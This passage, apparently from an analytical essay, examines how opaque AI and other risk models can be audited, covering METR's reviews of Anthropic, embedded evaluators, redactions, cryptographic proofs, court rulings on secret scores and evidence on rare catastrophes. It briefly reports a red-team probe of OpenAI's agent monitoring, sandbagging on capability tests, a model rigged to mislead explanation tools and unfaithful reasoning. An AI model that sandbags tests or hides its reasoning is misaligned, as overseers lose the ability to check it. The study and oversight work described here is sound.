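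METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes other problems with the survey. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and opening line that it would use the survey to decide whether the system had reached a dangerous level. Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant. One of them never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that no participant thought the system had reached that level. METR expected Anthropic to correct that sentence.

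METR could see most of this only because Anthropic privately gave it the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. Readers of the public report could learn that the staff agreed, but not how weak their agreement was as evidence. METR accepted the "very low" rating mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Such evidence isn't available for a system that stays inside the company, like Model 2, so a weak internal argument matters more for that kind of system.

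In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report, whose formula multiplies verbal ratings, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was because Anthropic's systems weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit than Anthropic did to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

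The difference matters because capability is rising. A finding of "low" risk might still hold for next year's system if it rests on good safeguards, but probably won't if it rests on limited ability. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read examples, which Anthropic left out of the public version, that made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

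This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. A reviewer who sees only that report can find gaps in what the developer wrote but has little chance of discovering something it left out. Anthropic could also veto both reviews. It vetoed neither and removed nothing from them, but readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have been published.

### Evaluators inside the company

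Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a closer arrangement in which a METR team has access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

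OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed range of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A warning delayed until two months after a release can't influence the decision to release.

Redactions can also help a lot in auditing a model without publishing it. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's systems were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that progress on well-specified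 tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. This is much better than no disclosure, because readers know roughly what is missing. But outsiders cannot use the missing evidence to check whether 2 is a better estimate than 1.3.

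The assessment also made it possible to compare what Anthropic said publicly and privately. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which put the best estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but "about two" would have told readers more, particularly since Anthropic's early warning threshold was a doubling.

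### Auditors who need the firm's permission

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic, unlike a bank with its supervisors, can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

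The November assessment provides some support for this. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's AI systems, and it disclosed all of this. It has also criticised Anthropic's reports quite sharply, so "no meaningful check" is an overstatement. The harder problem is that outsiders can't see criticisms that an evaluator decided not to make.

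An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' dependence on the companies they audit can distort their findings. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% were. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their emissions. Unlike the factories, Anthropic doesn't pay METR a fee, but a company that can choose its evaluator and withdraw access still has some of the same influence.

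In Florida, by contrast, the vendor depends on the auditors. A vendor that refuses to show its model to the specialists can't expect the Commission to accept it, and so loses insurers as customers. AI regulators could create similar pressure by requiring a full audit before release and choosing the auditor themselves.

Even a well-placed auditor needs time to follow up. Bot Mutiny describes an exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found several. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified the repairs.

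### Different facts for different readers

Most of these arrangements use tiered disclosure, in which the auditor or regulator sees everything and the public sees less. Jackson and colleagues recommend this for AI risk models. The public tier might contain the method, the result and a list of what is missing. Approved researchers could also see test data, and only the auditor would see material that could help someone build a weapon or copy the system.

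Such a scheme depends on who sorts the facts into tiers. Under Florida's law, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. A company with that much freedom can withhold facts because they are dangerous or because they are embarrassing, and its stated reason may be impossible to check.

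Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She has worked on METR's investigations, so she is partly setting a standard for her own colleagues. Her main reason is that the science is too young for audits in the usual sense. An accountant checks figures against settled rules, but there are no settled rules for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Evaluators must therefore use judgement, and if they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigator from a lenient one. Publication would also let rival companies copy safety methods that work.

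Cotra accepts that there are limits. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its code or prompts. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. The November assessment could not meet that standard, so the public has to rely much more on METR's judgement of that case.

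### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Cryptography can verify some facts without a trusted auditor, using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything more. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he would have to guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If he is right every time, she becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is red.

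In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that officials use such proofs for automated decisions. For an AI risk model, the procedure could work as follows.

1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short code that it calculates from the model. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the vendor can't later find a different model that fits it.
2. The vendor runs the model on an AI system and announces the rating.
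3. It publishes a proof that the committed model, given certain inputs, produced that rating.

A regulator can check the proof without seeing the model. The vendor can't quietly switch to a more lenient model for a favoured customer, and a developer that runs its own model can't adjust it after seeing an unwelcome result.

ZKAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, extends this to training. A developer commits to its training data and finished model, then proves that training on that data produced the model. An auditor can ask a question about the data, such as whether it contains a certain copyrighted picture, and get an answer with a proof that the answer is correct. The researchers got this to work for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than the leading AI systems. Producing the proofs takes much more computation than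 running the model.

A proof of this kind shows which model ran, but not whether the model is right. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its visa lottery because a programming error had drawn about 90% of the winners from the first two days of a month-long application period. If the department had committed to that program beforehand, it could have produced a valid proof that the program had run. The proof also doesn't show whether the inputs are true. If a developer enters an inflated test score, the proof will still confirm that the model calculated the resulting rating correctly.

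Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, also want to check some of the inputs. They propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that observes its work. That processor could certify that a developer used less than a stated amount of computation, or that a system scored below some limit on a test of dangerous capabilities, without revealing the system. Outsiders would need to be able to inspect the processor's design to have reason to trust it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train its system to do badly on the test. They call designing tests that resist this a very difficult open problem, and chips can't easily detect such training without exposing the developer's secrets.

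### Explanations after the fact

A vendor may offer to explain its model instead of disclosing it. Common explanation software takes one case, changes its inputs slightly many times, and reports which changes affected the result most. The auditor might learn, for example, that an AI system got a high risk rating mainly because it has access to the internet.

Rudin objected to this in a 2019 article on high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a person reading it can't tell whether their case is one of them. The objection doesn't apply to the INSEAD study's method, in which a simple model learns from a black box and then replaces it, because the simple model makes the decisions itself instead of explaining another model's.

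Developers can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that classified the Broward County defendants by race alone, but switched to a harmless fact when it detected the artificial cases that explanation software creates, which look slightly unlike real people. Two popular explanation tools then often gave the harmless fact as the main reason for the model's decisions. An auditor who could read the code would have found the trick quickly, but one who received only the explanations would probably have approved the model.

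The reasons a language model writes for its rating of an AI system may help an auditor, but they can be incomplete. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An auditor who reads that a system was rated well for its strong safeguards should therefore remove the safeguards from the evidence, run the rating model again and see whether the rating gets worse.

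## What does the law require of a model behind an official decision?

An audit can satisfy a regulator that a secret model works, yet leave the people the model rates unable to challenge their results. Even an accurate model makes mistakes about individuals, and the law often lets people contest a decision however well the model performs on average. Courts have disagreed about how much of the model a person needs to see to do so.

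### A secret score at sentencing

The best-known American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

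Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, gives defendants a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighted his answers. He relied on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had used a confidential report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court thought his position was different because he had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him. He could correct a wrong answer, or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

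That lets a defendant check the inputs but not the method. If the software had counted every arrest twice, Loomis's score would have been wrong even though his answers were right. The court tried to compensate by limiting how judges use the score. They may consider it, but must give independent reasons for the sentence and must not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Each report must also carry written warnings, including that the maker keeps the weights secret and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on offenders in Wisconsin. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the score.

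These limits are hard to apply because a judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but not to decide whether to imprison him, which is nearly the same question. The warnings don't specify how far to discount a score either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and had got few answers. Over her dissent, the court had also turned down a brief from the company that makes COMPAS. The two sides couldn't agree on how the software used gender, yet the court accepted that using gender made the scores more accurate. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

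### Houston's teachers

A year later, a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas took a much stricter view of secret scores in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, software that compares the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. The rating depended on the teacher's result divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A teacher with a score below −2 was rated "well below" expectations, so −2.01 and −1.99 led to different ratings. SAS, which makes EVAAS, kept the code secret from the teachers and the district, and the district never checked the scores.

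Teachers with a contract have a property interest in their jobs, so a public employer can't dismiss them without due process. In Texas this includes giving the reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Judge Stephen Smith found that Houston's teachers had no way to show errors in their EVAAS scores. Their own expert couldn't reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Because EVAAS compares teachers with one another, a teacher would also need the data behind everyone else's score to verify her own. The district had told teachers that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake, because it would have to pay to reanalyze the whole district, which might change other teachers' results.

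Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. An appeals court held that they needed to be able to run their own tests, and that a description of the laboratory's methods and a chance to question its director were not enough. Smith thought a general description of EVAAS was not enough either. SAS could keep its trade secrets, he wrote, but the district couldn't use them as an excuse for violating its employees' rights. The remedy was to drop the policy, which would leave the code secret.

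Houston argued, much as Wisconsin had, that the score was only one factor, but Smith didn't believe it. The district had made low scores a reason for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated "ineffective" based on their scores. The score's greater importance in Houston explains much of the difference between the two rulings. It also suggests that listing other reasons alongside a secret score gives an agency a better chance of getting around the Houston ruling, even if its officials would have decided differently without the score.

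Smith's requirement was also narrow. He asked whether teachers could check that the software had calculated their scores correctly, and treated whether EVAAS measures good teaching as a separate claim. The teachers lost that claim because a government's method needs only some rational connection to its purpose, and one of their experts accepted that EVAAS scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Under this ruling, a score that can get people fired has to be reproducible, but it doesn't have to be simple or even a very good measure of their work.

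The ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial but didn't decide it, and the two sides settled. The district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the AFT, the national teachers' union. According to a statement in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston* (2017), on Diane Ravitch's blog, the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

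### When a score counts as a decision

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to.

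*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan because of negative information from the agency. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied information to lenders.

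The Court disagreed, mainly because of how lenders used the score. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor, so the score by itself affected the applicant significantly. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection. The bank would have to give her an explanation that it couldn't provide, while SCHUFA would have the information but no duty to share it. The Court therefore held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision, which the law forbids unless one of the exceptions applies. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret this part of the GDPR.

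A vendor therefore can't avoid responsibility in Europe just by describing its score as advice. The European test is better than Wisconsin's because it depends on how people use the score, not on the reasons they write down. But applying it requires finding out how strongly they rely on the score, and the Court didn't say how often a lender must overrule the score for the rule not to apply.

### What the explanation must contain

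The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she needed the formula, her own data and the value the formula gave each item. To verify this information, the expert thought, she would also need a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a year.

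The EU Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company can't avoid this duty by saying its model is complex. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might explain that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

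Smith wanted the teachers to be able to check the calculation, whereas the EU Court wanted the applicant to understand it. But the company writes the explanation, so even a clear one can be false. Stewart's proposed right to submit altered inputs would help, since the phone customer could try the longer address history and see whether she passed.

The Court's ruling on trade secrets offers some protection against false explanations. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever that would reveal a trade secret. As with Florida's hurricane models, outside review protects people only if the reviewer has the expertise to find a mistake.

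### Models behind federal rules

The law treats a general rule differently from a decision about one person. If an American agency required extra safeguards for every AI system above some risk score, the Constitution wouldn't entitle each developer to a hearing. But the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments. Since the 1970s, courts have held that people can't comment properly unless the agency also discloses the data and methods it relies on.

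A leading case on models is *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2007. The agency had raised the daily driving limit for truck drivers from 10 hours to 11 and justified the increase with a model of fatigue and crash risk. The agency changed how the model treated hours at the wheel, but disclosed the new method only after the public comment period ended. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and the court struck down the 11-hour limit.

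In its undisclosed method, the agency had pooled all crashes after more than 12 hours of driving and plotted them at hour 17, without properly explaining why. This made the risk appear to rise more slowly around hour 11, the hour in dispute. A commenter who had seen the method could have pointed this out before the rule took effect.

But the duty to disclose has limits. A challenger must show that late disclosure did some harm, usually by identifying something useful it would have said. An agency can also correct the mistake and adopt the same rule again. The trucking agency restored the 11-hour limit within months, and that limit still applies. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued in 2008 that the duty has no basis in the Act's text. He is now on the Supreme Court, so the duty may be less secure than its long history suggests.

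### Health studies that nobody can publish in full

An agency that values disclosure could refuse to rely on any study or model that outsiders can't reproduce. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed something close to this in 2018, a rule requiring public data for the most important studies behind its major regulations. The final rule, published in January 2021, was less strict. It required the agency to give greater weight to studies of how a pollutant's dose affects health if outsiders could get the underlying data, and it let the administrator grant exemptions.

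Supporters argued that the public should be able to check the science behind expensive regulations. Kapoor and Narayanan's work on the civil war predictions shows that they had a reasonable case. Critics replied that the rule would sideline some of the best evidence on pollution, because health studies often rely on private patient data.

Their main example was the Harvard Six Cities study of 1993, which followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other factors, the researchers found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. They had promised the participants confidentiality, and removing names might not protect someone whose town, age and date of death remained in the data. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, was still able to arrange for independent researchers to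 examine the original data in confidence. In 2000 those researchers reported nearly the same result.

This study is the strongest counterexample to a strict rule on reproducibility, because it could be audited even though the public couldn't rerun it. Such a rule would have reduced the weight given to a finding that had passed a more thorough check than most published research gets. AI regulators would face a similar problem with tests of whether a system can help someone build a weapon, because publishing the questions and answers could be dangerous.

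The EPA's rule lasted less than a month. The agency had put it into effect immediately, treating it as internal procedure. A federal judge in Montana ruled on 27 January 2021 that it was more than procedural, which also undermined the legal authority the EPA had claimed for it. The new administration then asked the judge to cancel the rule. He did so on 1 February, and no court ever decided whether the rule was good for science.

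### The "gold standard science" order

A May 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), revived the idea for all federal agencies. It directs them to publish the data and models, including the models' source code, behind scientific information that has a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private decisions. Officials may not withhold a model on the ground that it is part of internal deliberations unless the head of the agency approves in writing. They must also document uncertainties, including how these carry through a model to its result.

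The order avoids the bluntest part of the EPA's approach by covering only information that an agency already has and respecting policies that protect personal data. But it directs agencies to weigh evidence partly by how transparent and replicable it is, so a study like Six Cities could still lose influence.

Other exceptions matter more for AI. Agencies needn't publish risk models they use to choose enforcement targets, presumably because publication would help people avoid detection. An agency's head decides whether the order applies to its national security work. The order also protects confidential business information, and the Department of Justice's *New Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"* explains that the usual exemption for such information still applies. An agency might therefore have to publish the code of an AI risk model it wrote itself but not the code of a vendor's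 secret software, which would give agencies that want to avoid disclosure a reason to buy the software.

The order also discourages "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" unless a law requires them or they are otherwise relevant to the agency's action. It criticises earlier officials for presenting a worst-case climate scenario as if it were likely. But an AI risk model may need to include unlikely scenarios because they would do the most damage. The exception for relevant assumptions would probably allow this, though an official could also cite the rule to leave such scenarios out.

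The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to rebuild public trust. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the order a "sea-change in national policy". *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), from the scientific federation FABBS, disputes the premise. It accepts that trust in scientists is lower than before the pandemic, but cites survey evidence that trust has recently risen.

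Critics have a stronger objection to how the order is enforced. Each agency must put a senior appointee in charge of alleged violations, and that person can correct scientific information and refer employees for discipline. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that this would let politicians overrule research they disliked. The order also creates no rights that outsiders can enforce in court, so a company or citizen who thinks an agency is hiding a model in breach of it has to rely on the agency's own process or find another law to sue under.

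The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies had to report their plans by 22 August. How much agencies publish will depend largely on how they interpret phrases such as "to the extent practicable".

### A refused developer and everyone else

Most of these rights would do little for a developer whose AI system a regulator refused to approve. The GDPR protects people, and a risk rating of an AI system isn't personal data. Constitutional due process does protect companies, but the developer would need a property interest, as the teachers had in their jobs. In one case that Smith discussed, the court held that teachers had no such interest in an annual bonus, and a developer applying for its first licence might be in a similar position. The developer would have a stronger claim if a law required the regulator to approve every system that met certain criteria, or if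 the regulator withdrew an existing approval.

Ordinary administrative law would help more. An American agency that rejects an application must normally give brief reasons, and a court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the agency's record. A regulator whose only reason was a high score from a vendor's secret software would probably struggle to defend its decision. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose system. The developer is entitled to the exact grounds and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond.

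At present a developer seldom has an official refusal to contest, because the EU Code and California's SB 53 deal with assessing and reporting risks and don't require permission to release a system. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that a June 2026 order asks companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess advanced systems before release. A second order and an industry accord followed in September. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If officials privately advised a company to delay a release, the company might have nothing to challenge in court, because judges generally review an agency's final actions and not its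 advice.

The public has even fewer rights when a regulator approves a product. Approving a single product usually doesn't count as making a general rule, so the agency needn't invite public comments unless a specific law requires it. Anyone who sues must also show a concrete injury of their own. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by doctors to looser rules for the abortion pill mifepristone, because they didn't prescribe the drug and couldn't show that the rules had harmed them. Someone who sued over the risk of a catastrophe that would affect everybody might well face the same objection.

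People can ask to see the regulator's documents, but the exemptions for business secrets may cover the parts that matter. Legislators can limit those exemptions. EU law, for example, gives special priority to disclosing information about emissions into the environment, and in 2019 an EU court ordered the release of unpublished cancer studies on the weedkiller glyphosate for that reason. No comparable priority exists for information about AI risks.

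The imbalance could also affect how a regulator sets its threshold. A developer with good lawyers can challenge a false alarm as soon as the regulator refuses approval, while hardly anyone can challenge a miss until the system has done harm. An official who wanted to stay out of court would therefore approve too many systems. A law requiring the regulator to publish its rating and reasons for approvals as well as refusals would partly remedy this.

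## Does this evidence apply to rare AI catastrophes?

A regulator that published its rating and reasons would still struggle to show that the rating was right. Researchers could test eCART and NEWS on thousands of outcomes, but the AI catastrophes that regulators most want to prevent have never happened, so no one can run a comparable test on a model that predicts them.

### When there are no outcomes to check

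Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per AI system per year, and another at 1 in 10,000. Regulators then observe 500 system-years without a catastrophe. The chance of such a record is 61% if the higher estimate is right and 95% if the lower one is. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should now be only about 61% confident in the lower one. Reaching 95% confidence would take roughly 3,300 system-years without a catastrophe, and by then the systems would hardly resemble the ones the models described.

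The usual measures of accuracy don't help when no catastrophe has occurred. The AUC compares harmful cases with harmless ones, so nobody can calculate it until at least one case has ended in harm. A record of zero catastrophes is also compatible with almost any low probability, so it provides very little evidence about calibration. A vendor may have good evidence that its model predicts lesser harms, such as fraud, but nobody can yet test the claim that it is "more accurate" about catastrophes.

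Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show such a model is valid without the outcomes it is meant to help avoid. They add that a risk model can help people make reasonable decisions even if it doesn't predict the future perfectly.

The lack of outcomes weakens both sides of the argument. The main reason to choose an opaque model is its extra accuracy, which is unproven for catastrophes. The finding that simple models are often nearly as accurate came from cases with known outcomes, so a regulator who applies it to catastrophes has to rely on indirect evidence, such as statistical theory, the record of other rare events and tests of a model's parts.

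### Bias and variance

The theory starts from a way of dividing up a model's average squared error:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain if someone fitted the model to many different samples and averaged its predictions. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict.

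In an invented example, 20% of AI systems with internet access cause minor harm, compared with 10% of systems without it. A detailed model estimates a separate rate for each group. A simple model ignores internet access and estimates one rate for all systems, which averages 15%. That average is five percentage points off for each group, so the simple model's squared bias is 25. The table shows each model's average error in estimating the two rates, in squared percentage points.

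| Systems observed in each group | Simple model (bias² + variance) | Detailed model (bias² + variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 | 0 + 125 = 125 |
| 25 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 |
| 100 | 25 + 6.25 = 31.25 | 0 + 12.5 = 12.5 |

With ten systems in each group, the simple model does better even though it ignores a fact that matters, but with 100 in each group it does much worse.

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, illustrate the same effect with an example from *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009). The example uses London's daily temperatures in 2000 and treats a cubic curve as the true pattern. A computer fits curves of differing complexity to 30 noisy observations and predicts the rest of the year. A cubic predicts best, but a quadratic, which is too simple to match the true pattern, predicts better than a polynomial of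 degree ten, which could match it exactly but also fits the noise.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also report a comparison on 20 real datasets. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Adding up the facts with equal weights, as Dawes did, predicted new cases better on average than regression. An even simpler rule did better still. It ranks the facts by how reliable each is alone, then decides on the first one that differs between the two schools. It used 2.4 facts on average, while regression used 7.7.

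According to early research that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, equal weights tend to predict better than fitted weights when the facts together explain no more than half the variation in the outcome, when there are at most ten cases per fact, and when the facts are correlated. Data about AI systems probably meet all three conditions.

But catastrophes are a more extreme case than scarce data. When no case has ended in harm, neither model can be fitted to outcomes, so experts have to estimate the numbers. Variance then means how much the answer would change if a regulator asked a different panel of experts. A model that needs more estimates gives the panel more to disagree about, which is still a reason to keep the model short. But without outcomes, a regulator can't tell whether the model's bias is modest or large. The simple model in the table did well with ten systems per group because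 its bias was modest. If the true rates had been 1% and 50%, it would have done much worse than the other model.

### Did a simple ratio predict which banks would fail?

Evidence from bank failures is closer to the problem of rare AI catastrophes than evidence from medical scores, since large banks rarely fail and a banking crisis can cost as much as a war. Regulators have two main ways to measure whether a bank has enough capital. The leverage ratio divides its capital by all its assets, treating a government bond and a loan to a shaky company alike. The risk-weighted ratio counts riskier assets more heavily. A bank with €4 of capital, €50 of government bonds weighted at zero and €50 of company loans weighted at 100% has a leverage ratio of 4% and a risk-weighted ratio of 8%.

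*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios of about 100 banks worldwide with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed a government rescue. Those banks had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different.

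Aikman and colleagues extended the comparison to 116 banks, of which 42 failed, and tested 11 indicators. For each indicator, they chose the cut-off that best separated the banks that failed from those that survived. The leverage ratio was below its cut-off of 4.15% at 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a difference of 39 percentage points. For the risk-weighted ratio, the difference was only about 22 points.

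Aikman and colleagues point out that the banks in these data still reported their risk-weighted ratios under Basel I, which used only a few fixed weights. The comparison is therefore between a simple rule and an even simpler one. It doesn't show that a simple rule beat a complex one, and it doesn't test the internal models that German banks later skewed.

The ranking also reversed in a sample of about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed after 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggest two explanations. Small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work well. Alternatively, because American regulators already set a minimum leverage ratio, banks may have met it while buying riskier assets, whose extra risk the leverage ratio doesn't measure. If the second explanation is right,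 the leverage ratio predicted well elsewhere partly because regulators weren't using it. An AI regulator should expect any simple indicator to predict less well once it becomes a rule.

Haldane and Madouros then used the American banks to test how much data a complex model needs. They compared a regression on five standard indicators (capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity) with regressions on each indicator alone. They fitted each model to thousands of random samples and tested it on other banks. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than all five one-indicator models, and worse than assigning every bank the same average risk. With samples of 1,000, it did better than assigning the average risk but still worse than the model using only liquidity. At the overall failure rate, a sample of 100 banks contains about five failures, or one per indicator,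 and a sample of 1,000 contains about 52.

This is good evidence that complex models do badly when failures are scarce. But Haldane and Madouros discarded every sample that contained no failures, and AI regulators have only samples of that kind. The failures of large banks also came mostly from a single crisis. Banks that collapse in the same panic are not independent cases, so 42 such failures tell us less about the next crisis than 42 independent ones would.

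### What modellers think of complex AI risk models

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance discussed how to model AI risk. Several members of Jackson's team build such models, which makes the team's doubts about complexity more persuasive. However, the workshop collected opinions and didn't test them.

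The participants doubted that extra detail is worth having when the data are so poor. A detailed model needs more estimates, and if little evidence supports them, the result may look precise but change a lot when someone adjusts one number.

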